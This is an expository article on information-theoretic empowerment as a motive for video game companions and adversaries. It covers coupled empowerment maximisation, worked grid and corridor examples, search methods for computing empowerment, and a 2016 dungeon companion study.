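# Empowerment as a motive for video game companions and adversaries, and as a model of players

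## Game characters without scripts, and what empowerment measures

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions could affect what the agent later perceives. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, suggesting that an animal with no particular goal might still do well by keeping its influence over its surroundings high. Some game researchers have since used it to choose the actions of non-player characters (NPCs), the software-controlled characters in a video game, so that they help or oppose a player without following a script. Others compute the player's empowerment to estimate how a level will feel or to explain what people choose to explore.

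### How studios build characters

*Modeling Motivation for Adaptive Nonplayer Characters in Dynamic Computer Game Worlds* (Merrick, 2008) sorts non-player characters (NPCs) into three types. Enemies attack the player, partners fight or trade on the player's side, and support characters are the merchants, guards and innkeepers who hand out quests and goods. A companion is a partner whose job is to support the player, and an adversary is an NPC whose job is to oppose or challenge the player.

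Most game characters follow rules. Merrick and Maher (2009), in *Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from the role-playing game Baldur's Gate, in which a warrior whose nearest enemy is more than 3 but no more than 8 units away takes out either a melee or a ranged weapon and attacks. A finite state machine groups such rules into modes, such as patrolling or fleeing, and adds conditions for switching between them. Dungeon Siege, The Sims and Half-Life all use finite state machines. A behaviour tree arranges checks and actions in a hierarchy that the game works through at every update. In each case a designer writes the conditions in advance, and the character has no sensible response to a situation that fits none of them. This is why an innkeeper may drink from the same mug of ale until somebody talks to him.

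Planning and learning shift only some of this work to the machine. A planner simulates possible futures and picks actions that lead to a goal, but someone has to specify the goal. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton point out in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* that earlier companions that inferred a player's intentions, including one that helped a player kill ghosts in a maze, needed designers to define in advance what each outcome was worth. A trained policy learns which actions to take in which situations through a great deal of practice, and it is limited by what it practised. Microsoft researchers applied reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) to the fighters in the Xbox game Tao Feng. Because the reward covered only fighting, the fighters could get better only at that. Studios also tend to freeze a neural network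 before release, since one that keeps learning from players can become erratic.

All this is tolerable as long as the world stays as the designer left it. But in online worlds, players build houses and craft objects that no rule mentions. Procedural content generation, the creation of levels, items or rules by an algorithm, can even change what a character can do from one game to the next. For example, a rule about enemies within 8 units doesn't help a character that has just gained the ability to open doors.

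The commercial companions of 2025 and 2026 combine these older methods with language models. In May 2025 Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to Fortnite. Players could recruit him to their squad, and Google's Gemini model generated his replies. The same year, Krafton announced PUBG Ally, a teammate for its shooter PUBG that takes spoken requests through a small language model on the player's computer. A language model helps with requests that no designer foresaw, but working out, unasked, which move would leave the player better off is a different problem. No studio appears to have shipped a game that uses empowerment. Guckelsberger and colleagues name two industry requirements that would make it hard to use, predictability and performance. A character that adapts freely will sometimes surprise its makers, and calculating empowerment takes a lot of computation.

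### Motives that need no task

An intrinsic motivation is a drive that a program computes from an agent's own interaction with its world, without an outside goal or score. The idea comes from psychology, where one example is a well-fed animal's urge to explore. *Predicting Player Experience without the Player* (Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues, 2017) adopts a strict version from the roboticists Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, in which the drive may depend only on comparing information from different stimuli, regardless of what the stimuli mean. This rules out a built-in taste for gold but allows an attraction to whatever a character cannot yet predict. A character with that attraction will still function in a generated game that has no gold.

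Kathryn Merrick and Mary Lou Maher gave NPCs such drives and called them curious characters. They kept reinforcement learning but replaced task-specific rewards with a general motivation signal. Merrick gives the example of a guard learning a patrol route. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the guard needs a reward at each point along the route, so the designer must already know the map. A guard motivated to visit interesting places can find a route alone, and can change it when players change what is interesting. Merrick compared characters that sought novelty and interest with those that sought competence, scoring them on the variety and complexity of the behaviour they learned in simulated game scenarios. The characters that sought competence adapted better when the world changed.

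These characters had no regard for the player. They "act in solitude", as Guckelsberger and colleagues put it. A curious guard, for example, has no reason to help the player or to stay out of the doorway.

Empowerment belongs to the same family of drives as curiosity. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) open *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even if they had no bottle to open, just as they would rather be free than imprisoned before they have decided where to go. Curiosity rewards an agent for learning, while empowerment rewards it for being somewhere with many options, whether or not it learns anything there. An agent that already has plenty of options therefore has no reason to explore further, and Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as a complement to curiosity.

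### Empowerment as a channel capacity

The formal definition treats the agent's body as a communication channel. The action is the message sent, the world carries it, and the agent's later perception is what is received. The message gets through if different actions lead to different perceptions.

Let $A$ be the action and $S$ the sensor state that follows. Information theory measures what gets through as the mutual information,

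$$I(S;A) = H(S) - H(S \mid A),$$

where $H(S)$ is the entropy of the perception, the uncertainty about it before anyone knows the action, and $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. This quantity depends on how often the agent uses each action: an agent that always does the same thing sends no message. Empowerment removes the dependence by taking the best case, which is the capacity of the channel. For a sequence of $n$ actions starting from state $s_t$,

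$$\mathfrak{E}^n(s_t) = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(S_{t+n}; A_t^n \mid s_t).$$

The number $n$ is the lookahead. The maximum runs over all probability distributions $p(a_t^n)$ on action sequences. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes the distribution that achieves the maximum as a device for scoring a state. That distribution does not predict how the agent will act. Empowerment measures what the agent could do, so a character with high empowerment may well be standing still.

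In a deterministic world the formula collapses into counting. Each action sequence has exactly one outcome, so $H(S \mid A) = 0$ and only $H(S)$ is left to maximise. Entropy is greatest when all reachable perceptions are equally likely, and the agent can arrange this by picking one sequence for each perception and using them equally often. With $N$ distinguishable perceptions in reach,

$$\mathfrak{E}^n = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N}\log_2\frac{1}{N} = \log_2 N.$$

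In this example, a character on a square grid can move north, east, south or west or stay idle, and it perceives only its own position. Walking into a wall leaves it where it is. From an open cell, one step can lead to five positions, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. Two steps give 25 action sequences but only 13 positions, because north-then-east ends in the same cell as east-then-north, so its empowerment is $\log_2 13 = 3.70$ bits. The same counting method gives the other rows.

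| Where the character is | Cells in reach, one step | Bits | Cells in reach, two steps | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 | 13 | 3.70 |
| Beside a long wall | 4 | 2.00 | 9 | 3.17 |
| Corner of a large room | 3 | 1.58 | 6 | 2.58 |
| Inside a corridor one cell wide | 3 | 1.58 | 5 | 2.32 |
| Dead | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Much of the interest in empowerment for games comes from the case in the last row. All five inputs leave a dead character with the same perception, so its empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$. An agent that seeks high empowerment therefore avoids death without anyone telling it to.

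To use empowerment as a motive, the program simulates each available action, computes the empowerment of the resulting state, and takes the action with the highest expected empowerment. A character that starts in the corner and looks two steps ahead first moves along a wall, to a position from which it can reach 8 cells (3.00 bits). It then moves towards the middle of the room, where no further move can increase its empowerment.

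The choice of lookahead can change how positions rank. The corner and the corridor have the same empowerment at one step, but the corridor has less at two. Klyubin and colleagues computed five-step values for a maze of 10 by 10 cells. These ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which corresponds to 11 and 46 reachable cells. Salge and colleagues note that with a lookahead of 100, the agent could reach every cell from every other, so all cells would have the same value and the agent would have no reason to prefer any of them.

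### What noise and limited senses do to the value

Noise lowers empowerment because it raises $H(S \mid A)$. A character with two moves, left and right, has 1 bit of empowerment if both always work. If one move in ten goes the wrong way, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits and empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. If left and right are equally likely whichever move it chooses, empowerment is zero, although the character still moves about as much as before. Outside the deterministic case, the program can't just count reachable states and needs an iterative procedure, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, to find the maximum.

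Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2014), in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, tested whether this makes a practical difference. Their agent started on top of a wall between two rooms and could drop into either one, but could not climb back. With no noise, it chose east and west about equally often over 1,000 runs. They then gave the eastern room a 50 per cent chance in each run of scrambling the controls, so that north moved the agent south, for example. The agent now went west every time. A comparison algorithm that only estimated freedom of movement hardly changed its choices, because the agent could still move with scrambled controls.

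Limited senses work differently, by making outcomes that differ in the world count as the same outcome. Klyubin and colleagues placed a box in the middle of an open grid and varied whether the agent could push it and whether it could perceive it. When the agent could push the box but not perceive it, every cell had the same five-step empowerment, as if there were no box. When it could do both, the cells near the box had higher empowerment, because two paths to the same cell counted separately if they left the box in different places. When the agent could not push the box, the cells around it had lower empowerment, whether or not the agent could perceive the box.

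### What "task-independent" leaves to the designer

Salge and colleagues call empowerment local, universal and task-independent. Local means that an agent can compute its empowerment from the dynamics of its surroundings, without knowing the whole world. Universal means that the same formula applies to any agent whose actions and perceptions can be described with probabilities, such as a bacterium or a game character. Task-independent means that the formula contains no goal or external reward.

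The designer still supplies a list of actions, a set of sensors, a lookahead and a forward model, which is a procedure that predicts what the agent will perceive after a given action. The sensors deserve particular scrutiny because the choice of sensors can steer the agent's behavior. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents them as a matrix that selects which components of the future state the agent seeks to control. A designer who wants a character to take an interest in boxes can let it perceive boxes, which still steers the character, though less directly than a reward for pushing them.

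Although a game's rules are already code, the forward model is harder to build when other characters are involved. Predicting the next state then means predicting what they will do, and the code does not contain a human player's decisions. The computation also grows quickly with the number of steps, since five actions give 25 sequences of two steps and almost 10 million of ten. Empowerment is also unsuited to some tasks. For example, an agent that maximises it will not fetch treasure from a dead end.

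Before anyone applied empowerment to companions, Anthony and colleagues used it to play games. They gave their agent a second horizon, so that it planned a few steps and then roughly forecast its options after those. In a puzzle modelled on Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, a box blocked the only door and the agent had no instructions. With a forecast of three further steps, about 95 per cent of the four-step sequences it selected pushed the box either clear of the door or into the doorway. With a forecast of five, nearly 93 per cent instead left the agent next to the untouched box, which it could still push to either side. Leaving the door blocked kept more options open, because the agent could reach 38 states from that position, against 31 after clearing the door.

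In the second game, a simplified Pac-Man with three ghosts and no pills, the score was the number of time steps survived. An agent without the second horizon did not try to avoid the ghosts, however far ahead it planned, because it counted a future in which it was dead as one more reachable state. Adding a second horizon of just one step was enough to make it flee, and longer ones helped further. This is decent evidence that empowerment can stand in for a survival goal, at least in a game with no other goal. Anthony and colleagues acknowledge that the rules of many games already encode part of the task.

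In both games, only the agent's own empowerment counted. The calculation included the ghosts as moving hazards whose algorithm the agent knew, and would not have included a second person waiting behind the blocked door. To create a companion using the same mathematics, Guckelsberger and colleagues added the player's empowerment to the character's own, along with the character's influence on what the player perceives. They called this coupled empowerment maximisation.

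## How a character weighs its own options against the player's

Under coupled empowerment maximisation (CEM), an NPC scores every available action and takes the highest-scoring one. The score is a weighted sum of the NPC's own empowerment, the player's empowerment, and the transfer empowerment from the NPC to the player, which measures how much the NPC could affect what the player perceives. The designer chooses the weights. A positive weight on the player's empowerment should make the NPC act like a companion, and a negative weight should make it act like an adversary.

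### The formula and the order of computation

Transfer empowerment is a channel capacity like ordinary empowerment, except that the two ends of the channel belong to different characters. The NPC's actions go in and the player's perception comes out:

$$\mathfrak{E}^{T,n}(s) = \max_{p(a^N)} I(S^P; A^N \mid s).$$

Here $A^N$ is a sequence of $n$ NPC actions and $S^P$ is what the player perceives afterwards. The value is zero when nothing the NPC can do within $n$ steps would predictably affect what the player perceives.

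Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, give the full rule for one NPC and one player who take turns. In state $s_t$ the NPC chooses

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_{a_t}\Big(\alpha_N\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^{N,n}(s_{t+2})] + \alpha_P\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^{P,n}(s_{t+1})] + \alpha_T\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^{T,n}(s_{t+2})]\Big).$$

The letters N, P and T stand for the NPC, the player and the transfer between them. Each $\alpha$ is a weight, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value if the NPC takes action $a_t$. Each character's empowerment is measured from its own next turn. The NPC moves at time $t$, the player at $t+1$, and the NPC again at $t+2$, so the player's empowerment has an earlier time index.

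For each available action, the program goes through four steps:

1. It predicts the states that the action may lead to at $t+1$, with their probabilities.
2. It predicts the replies that the player could make in each of those states, and the states that would follow at $t+2$.
3. It computes the player's empowerment in the states at $t+1$, and the NPC's own empowerment and the transfer empowerment in the states at $t+2$.
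4. It averages each kind of empowerment over its states, giving likelier states more weight, then multiplies the three averages by their $\alpha$ and adds them up.

The NPC takes the action with the highest total. After the player acts, it recalculates from the new state. The companion that Guckelsberger and colleagues built in 2016 shared its dungeon with enemies that moved after it and before the player, so its program also had to predict their moves.

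None of this refers to the player's goal. Guckelsberger and colleagues assume that more options give a player a better chance of reaching whatever goal they have. They add that progress in most games brings more options, for example through new units in a strategy game or stronger weapons in a shooter. Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search*, agree about most games but mention StarCraft as a complication. A StarCraft player builds up an army, which raises empowerment, and then has to lose much of it to defeat the opponent. A companion with a short lookahead would foresee the losses but not the victory they make possible.

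### A corridor with one closed end

A small example shows how the three terms conflict. Suppose the player stands in cell 1, at the closed left end of a long corridor one cell wide. Both characters can step left, step right or stay still, and neither can walk through the other. The lookahead is 2, and each calculation treats the other character as stationary. Each character perceives its own position, and the player also sees other characters up to two cells away.

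Guckelsberger and colleagues chose the supportive weights below for their companion after some experimenting: 0.5 for the player, 0.2 for the NPC and 0.3 for transfer. The adversarial weights are the defaults from their 2018 study: −0.5 for the player, 0.5 for the NPC and 0.1 for transfer.

| NPC stands at | Player's empowerment (bits) | NPC's own (bits) | Transfer (bits) | Supportive score | Adversarial score |
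|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.79 | **0.95** |
| Cell 3 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.58 | 1.38 | 0.66 |
| Cell 4 | 1.58 | 2.32 | 1.58 | **1.73** | 0.53 |
| Cell 5 | 1.58 | 2.32 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 0.47 |

All the values come from counting reachable cells. With the NPC at cell 2, the player can't leave cell 1 and has 0 bits of empowerment. The player can reach two cells when the NPC is at cell 3, and three when it is at cell 4 or beyond. The NPC can reach three cells from cell 2 (cells 2, 3 and 4) and five from cell 4, where it can move up to two steps either way.

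Transfer empowerment depends on how many different things the player could end up seeing. From cell 4, the NPC can finish its two steps in cell 2, in cell 3 or somewhere out of sight, so there are three possibilities. From cell 5 it cannot reach cell 2, which leaves two.

A companion that starts at cell 2 therefore backs away through cell 3 to cell 4, and stops there because it no longer takes up any room that the player could use within two steps, and going further would only reduce its own influence. An adversary instead walks up to cell 2, where it gives up some of its own options to take away all of the player's. Neither character has a programmed rule for making way or blocking, and they differ only in their weights.

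### Why transfer empowerment and separate sensors are necessary

Without the transfer term, the companion still steps out of the player's way, but cell 4 and every cell after it have the same score, 1.26, so the companion could wander off down the corridor without lowering its score. The problem is worse in a dungeon of rooms and corridors, because a corridor lowers the companion's own empowerment and it would rather stay in the last room than follow the player.

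Guckelsberger and colleagues say that transfer empowerment maintains "operational proximity", meaning that the NPC stays where it can affect the player, which isn't always nearby. An NPC that can't fight but can operate terminals might be most useful far from the player, where it can unlock doors or trap enemies.

The pull has a limited range. In the corridor, transfer empowerment is zero from cell 6 onwards, because the NPC can't get into the player's view from there in two steps. A companion at cell 6 still comes back, since cell 5 has a higher score. But at cell 7 its options are cells 6, 7 and 8, which all score 1.26, so it has no reason to return. A longer lookahead or a player who can see farther would extend the range.

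These results depend on the player and the NPC perceiving different things. If the player could see the whole corridor, the player could distinguish every position the NPC could reach, just as the NPC can. Transfer empowerment would then equal the NPC's own empowerment in every row of the table, and the weight on transfer would act as extra weight on the NPC's own options. Cell 4 and all the cells beyond it would score 1.95 under the supportive weights, so the companion would again have no reason to stay close.

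Guckelsberger and colleagues call the separation of sensors "crucial" for this reason. In their dungeon, each character perceives its own position, rotation and health. It also perceives which other characters are within a fixed radius and their relative positions, but not their health. The player's sensor also includes whether the game is running, won or lost. Letting every character perceive everything would be easier in a simulated world, so the designer has to restrict the sensors.

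### A player who acts at random

To predict the player's reply, the NPC needs a player model. Guckelsberger and colleagues used the simplest one available, which treats every action open to the player as equally likely. If the player can move in four directions, shoot or stay idle, each of the six actions gets a probability of one sixth.

The program uses this uniform model, in which every action is equally likely, only to predict what the other character will do in between. When it computes the player's empowerment, it takes the best distribution over the player's actions, as the definition requires, so it measures the player's options as if the player could make full use of them.

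The advantage is that the NPC needs no data about players and no knowledge of the game's goal, but it gives absurd replies as much weight as sensible ones. If a companion with one health point left stands in the player's line of fire, one in six of the player's possible replies would kill it. A dead character has no empowerment, so the companion's own expected empowerment falls by roughly a sixth, however friendly the player is. The 2016 companion kept out of the player's line of fire for this reason until Guckelsberger and colleagues added a "trust" correction that ignores such replies.

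The 2018 adversary has a similar flaw. The NPC has a drive to survive, but its model of the player has none, so it treats the player as equally likely to walk into danger or stay safe. Guckelsberger and colleagues suggest modelling the player as an empowerment maximiser too. They advise against assuming that the player wants to minimise the NPC's empowerment, because people often prefer to avoid enemies unless fighting helps them win. This keeps the method general and would probably predict most players better than assuming random moves, but it would still mispredict a player who gives up options to reach a goal.

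### From creative machines to the Three Laws of Robotics

CEM first appeared in *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues, 2016), which examined three systems in which machines make art or music with each other or with people. Curious Whispers is a group of small robots that play tunes to each other, Shimon is a robot that improvises on the marimba with a pianist, and the Drawing Apprentice takes turns with a person to add lines to a drawing. Shimon and the Drawing Apprentice support their partners only in ways that a designer specified in advance. The robots in Curious Whispers are more flexible, but nothing leads them to help or hinder one another deliberately.

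The 2016 formula covers any number of agents. Each agent maximises its own empowerment, and every other agent's empowerment enters with its own weight and a plus or minus sign. With two agents, the score is

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^2] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^1],$$

where agent 1 is choosing the action and agent 2 is the one it supports. There was no transfer term yet. Guckelsberger and colleagues introduced that soon afterwards, when they adapted the idea to game companions.

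A machine that limits a person's options may help them, just as a painting teacher may help a student by forbidding a technique for a while. The Drawing Apprentice could do something similar by taking away all but the thick brushes or by showing the canvas in greyscale. In Curious Whispers, a hostile robot could drown out a performance so that the other robots can't tell the tunes apart.

These are thought experiments, and the paper includes no tests of them. Guckelsberger and colleagues also concede that an agent might struggle to decide when to lift a helpful restriction. They suggest minimising the person's empowerment as a shortcut, which leaves open how the agent would distinguish restrictions that teach the person from those that only hinder them.

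Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, applied the same quantities to robots, developing an idea that Salge, Glackin and Polani had presented at a workshop in 2014. In Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot must not injure people or let them come to harm, must obey them unless this would cause harm, and must protect itself as long as neither of the other laws forbids it. Salge and Polani argue that no current robot could follow these sentences, partly because people themselves disagree about what counts as harm. They propose to give the robot three numbers to maximise:

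- The person's empowerment takes the place of the law against harm, since an injured or trapped person has fewer options.
- Transfer empowerment from the person to the robot takes the place of obedience, since it is high where the person's actions reliably affect the robot.
- The robot's own empowerment takes the place of self-protection.

They claim this would capture the intention behind the laws in a form that works for many kinds of robot, but they don't present it as a complete account of ethical behaviour.

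The evidence consists of simulations of a robot and a person on a flat surface. In one of them, a laser bars the person's way but doesn't harm the robot, whose body can block the beam. Once the person is close enough to walk through, their empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam. When the robot is too far away to affect what the person can do, its position makes no difference.

In another simulation the robot shuts down automatically whenever it is too close to the person, so its own empowerment is zero there. Salge and Polani predicted the person's next three steps first with 2,000 random paths, and then with a better model that included the person's movement toward the upper left. With the better model, the zone to avoid shifted the same way, and the difference between good and bad positions became sharper. The robot valued the same positions differently only because its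 model of the person had changed, which is another instance of the uniform player problem.

The shutdown also creates a ring of higher transfer empowerment around the person, who can stop the robot by stepping towards it. In another version, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see them. Transfer empowerment is then high wherever the robot has a clear line of sight to the person, because the person can in effect steer it.

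Salge and Polani present these results as maps of how good each robot position is. The maps are good evidence of where each quantity would draw a robot, but they don't show a robot helping a person over time.

Their transfer empowerment runs in the opposite direction from the game formula's, and they give two reasons for preferring theirs. A robot can make itself more responsive, whereas a person shouldn't have to change their behaviour for the robot's benefit. Control over a shared part of the world is also limited, so a robot that maximises its influence over a person may take control away from them. In the shutdown simulation, the robot's own empowerment starts to drop in exactly the area where the person gains influence over it. This seems a fair criticism of the game version. NPC-to-player transfer empowerment rewards a companion for being able to affect what the player perceives, whether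 or not the player would welcome it, and only the weight on the player's own empowerment protects against this.

Salge and Polani are open about what they haven't solved:

- **Knowing the person.** The robot has to recognise people and estimate what they can do and perceive. Empowerment treats a model's ignorance like noise in the world, so a robot that is still learning about people may avoid them.
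- **The time horizon.** A robot that looks a few seconds ahead can stop a bullet, but it would oppose any restriction that pays off later, such as an environmental law.
- **The weights.** Strict priority for the person's empowerment would in practice silence the other two quantities, because there is nearly always some tiny gain to make for the person. Weights avoid this, but nobody has a principled way to set them. Salge and Polani conjecture that maximising human empowerment over a long enough horizon would make the other two unnecessary, since a robot that wants to help next year has to survive until then.
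- **Plans that can't react.** The standard calculation fixes each sequence of actions in advance and only looks at the result. It leaves out plans such as "if the person goes left, I follow", although responding to each other is most of what two characters do together.

The last of these also applies to the game version. An NPC that looks three steps ahead compares fixed three-step sequences, even though it will reconsider after every move.

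### What one decision costs

Empowerment already takes a lot of computation to calculate, and CEM multiplies the amount. Suppose the NPC and the player each have five actions, and every action has a single outcome. To choose one move, the program must evaluate 5 states on the player's turn and 25 on the NPC's. With a lookahead of 3 and a reply after every action, each of these 30 states has $25^3 = 15{,}625$ possible continuations, or about 470,000 in total. One more step of lookahead raises the total to 11.7 million. A program that recognises repeated states can avoid some of this work, but each further step still multiplies the number of continuations by 25. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of characters, so Guckelsberger and colleagues recommend coupling each agent to only a few others.

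This is why the lookahead in the dungeon studies was only 2 or 3. An earlier workaround was to try a random sample of action sequences. Salge and his colleagues had used this to look 15 steps ahead in a block world with 12 actions, and found that it fails at bottlenecks. If a rich area lies beyond a narrow bridge, hardly any random sequences cross the bridge, so the calculation misses what is on the other side.

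Salge and colleagues tried to fix this in 2018 with UCT, a widely used form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). A tree search simulates one continuation after another and stores them as branches of a tree, so that later simulations can concentrate on the branches that look promising. A game-playing program usually judges a branch by how often it leads to a win. In the 2018 version there is nothing to win, so every branching point keeps a list of the different perceptions that the agent has reached through it. When all the actions at some point have had at least one try, the search continues with the action $c$ that has the highest value of

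$$\frac{\text{perceptions found through } c}{\text{visits to } c} + 0.01\sqrt{\frac{\log(\text{visits to the root})}{\text{visits to } c}}.$$

The fraction is high for an action that keeps leading to new results, and the square root is high for an action the search has rarely tried. When time runs out, the agent takes the first move with the longest list, which should be the move with the highest empowerment.

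Salge and colleagues also tried three modifications. *Novelty bias* gives an action extra credit for perceptions that no alternative action has led to, such as those on the far side of a doorway. *Aggregated empowerment* counts what the agent perceives during a sequence of actions as well as at its end, so even one sequence is informative. *Full branching* tries every possible action at the last step.

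Salge and colleagues tested these methods in a world resembling Minecraft, where the agent has 12 actions and can walk, climb, and pick up or place blocks. Lava spreads through the world, and the agent dies if it is next to any. It perceives only its own position. They generated 1,000 random worlds of 7 by 7 by 7 cells and computed the best move in each by exhaustive search over four-step sequences, which took 22,621 calls to the forward model. They then gave each method half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of that number of calls.

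With the smallest budgets, random sampling did no better than chance. It found an optimal move in about a quarter of the worlds, and its average choice led to about 70 per cent as many reachable states as the best one. Plain UCT also did no better than chance at these budgets, but the versions with aggregated empowerment or full branching did. With medium budgets, novelty bias improved every version it was added to. Random sampling became more competitive as the budget approached that of the exhaustive search, where sampling saves little computation.

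The bridge test is closer to the method's intended use. The agent stood on a small platform in a sea of lava, and a narrow bridge led to a much larger area. There are almost 62 billion ten-step sequences in this world, and each method could use at most 10,000 calls to the forward model. Over 100 runs, the agent headed for the bridge 2 per cent of the time with random sampling and 52 per cent of the time with UCT and all the modifications.

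That is a large improvement, although the agent still missed the bridge nearly half the time. Plain UCT stayed below 5 per cent, so most of the improvement came from full branching and aggregated empowerment. As Salge and colleagues acknowledge, aggregated empowerment measures something slightly different from ordinary empowerment, so part of the gain came from changing what was measured.

The method also needs a complete model of the world, even though the agent perceives only a small part of it. Nobody can check its choices against the exact answer for long sequences, since computing that answer is what the method is meant to avoid. Because it estimates empowerment by counting, it works only in discrete worlds without chance. This is a serious restriction for CEM, since an NPC that expects its player to act at random is in a world full of chance, even if the rules of the game contain none.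 Salge and colleagues tested the method with a single agent and left worlds with chance to future work.

Other researchers avoid searching through sequences by training neural networks to estimate empowerment. Guckelsberger and colleagues considered these methods the most promising way to scale up CEM, and cited work by Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende from 2015, Karol Gregor and colleagues from 2016, and Maximilian Karl and colleagues from 2017. A common approach is to train a network $q$ to guess from the outcome $S$ which action sequence $A$ the agent used. For any such network,

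$$I(S;A) \geq H(A) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(A \mid S)].$$

If the guesses are good, different actions must lead to recognisably different outcomes, and the right-hand side is close to the true mutual information. If the network is badly trained, the estimate is too low, and the agent may overlook options it has. Salge and Polani point out that Mohamed and Rezende's method doesn't need an explicit forward model, an advantage that would matter most for predicting human players. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) later used transfer empowerment for groups of agents that learn together.

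## The dungeon companion of 2016

In 2016, Guckelsberger and colleagues built the first game character to run on CEM, a companion in a small dungeon game. They tested in four situations whether it would protect the player, help without getting in the way, and keep itself alive. It did all three, but only after they had corrected two faults in how it judged danger, and with weights they found by trial and error.

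### Three duties and a small dungeon

Players remember good companions, such as Ellie in The Last of Us or Dogmeat, the dog in Fallout, and bad ones annoy them. In a study by Martin Cerny, one player disliked a companion who "prioritises getting to the exit herself over helping". Guckelsberger and colleagues took from this that a companion has to balance support against independence, and they set it three duties:

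1. Protect the player, so that the player can go on playing.
2. Support the player without hindering them, and stay where support is possible.
3. Preserve itself, so that it can go on helping.

The researchers worded the duties to fit many genres, leaving out exits, treasure and any other goal specific to one game. They used the duties to judge what the companion did, but didn't program them as rules. The companion only computes the weighted sum of the three kinds of empowerment. The weights do follow the duties' priorities to some extent, at 0.5 for the player's empowerment, 0.3 for transfer and 0.2 for the companion's own.

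In the game, the player and the companion move through rooms joined by corridors, defeat enemies and try to reach a goal. The player moves first in each round, then the companion, then the enemies. A character can step in any of four directions, shoot or stay idle. Its shots hit only characters within range in the direction it faces, and it turns by moving. Every character has health points.

The enemies always shoot at or chase whichever is closer, the player or the companion, so the companion can predict them. It predicts the player with the uniform model, which treats six actions as equally likely. The player and the companion each perceive other characters up to two cells away, and the lookahead is 2.

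Guckelsberger and colleagues chose a dungeon game partly because the genre traditionally relies on chance and procedural content generation, which are hard for scripted characters to handle. Its turns and cells also simplify the computation. For each situation, they mapped how each kind of empowerment would change if the companion stood somewhere else. Then they let the companion act, watched it and put videos online. They started with plain CEM and added a correction when the behaviour went wrong.

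### An enemy takes aim at the player

In the first situation, an enemy facing the player is about to fire a fatal shot. The companion, which faces the enemy, shoots it. Death would reduce the player's empowerment to zero, so the player's empowerment is highest if the companion shoots the enemy from close range, or steps between the two and takes the bullet. It is lower if the companion faces the player, because the companion's weapon could then hit the player.

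Guckelsberger and colleagues report that the companion kills the enemy whenever the weight on the player's empowerment is above zero, whatever the weights on its own empowerment and on transfer empowerment. It does so even when the enemy poses no threat to the companion. If the weight on the player's empowerment were zero, the companion would have no reason to protect the player, since it does not perceive the player's health.

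The companion protected the player only if its lookahead was greater than the player's number of health points. With a lookahead of 2, it would ignore an enemy shooting at a player who had three points left. This is because in many games, a character with one health point runs and shoots as well as one with full health. Unlike an injured animal, the character keeps all its options until it dies, so its empowerment stays the same until death is within the lookahead.

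A longer lookahead would solve this but require far more computation. To protect a player with four health points, the companion would need a lookahead of 5. With six actions for each of the two characters, that means up to $36^5$, or about 60 million, continuations from every state it evaluates, compared with 1,296 for a lookahead of 2. Guckelsberger and colleagues also expected that looking so far ahead could make the companion overcautious.

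Their solution was to make actions less reliable as health falls, which they called health-performance consistency. Guckelsberger and colleagues wrote the formula most clearly in 2018. If $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the original probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, the new probability is

$$p^*(s' \mid s, a) = \begin{cases} 1 - \gamma + \gamma\, p(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } s' = s,\\ \gamma\, p(s' \mid s, a) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \gamma = \frac{h}{h_{\max}}.$$

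Here $h$ is the character's current health and $h_{\max}$ its maximum. At full health $\gamma$ is 1 and nothing changes. At half health, every action has a one-in-two chance of doing nothing. (In the 2016 version, an action that fails has the same result as staying idle.)

The effect is easy to calculate for a character on open floor that can only move or stay idle, perceives its own position and looks one step ahead. Its empowerment is 2.32 bits at full health, 1.53 bits at three quarters, 1.00 bit at half and 0.50 bits at a quarter. A wound now lowers empowerment immediately, even when the character looks only one step ahead.

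With this correction, the companion protected the player from wounds as well as from death. The map also showed clearly in which positions the companion's shot would help the player and in which it would not. Guckelsberger and colleagues kept the correction in all the later situations.

They describe the correction as a shortcut that saves computation and say that supportive behaviour would emerge without it if the lookahead were long enough. This is true in principle, but their companion looked only two steps ahead, and without the correction it would have ignored most of the shots a player can survive.

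The correction also makes the method a little less general, because someone has to tell the program which number in the game stands for health. In an earlier design by Jacquelyne Forgette and Michael Katchabaw, NPCs satisfy desires such as hunger. Guckelsberger and colleagues criticise that design because it depends on what the sensor readings mean and so does not suit generated games. The correction has a milder form of the same problem, since a designer would have to label oxygen or shields if a generated game used them in place of health.

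### Following through a corridor without blocking the way

In the second situation, the player leaves a room through a corridor one cell wide. The companion will follow only if transfer empowerment outweighs the options the companion loses by entering the corridor.

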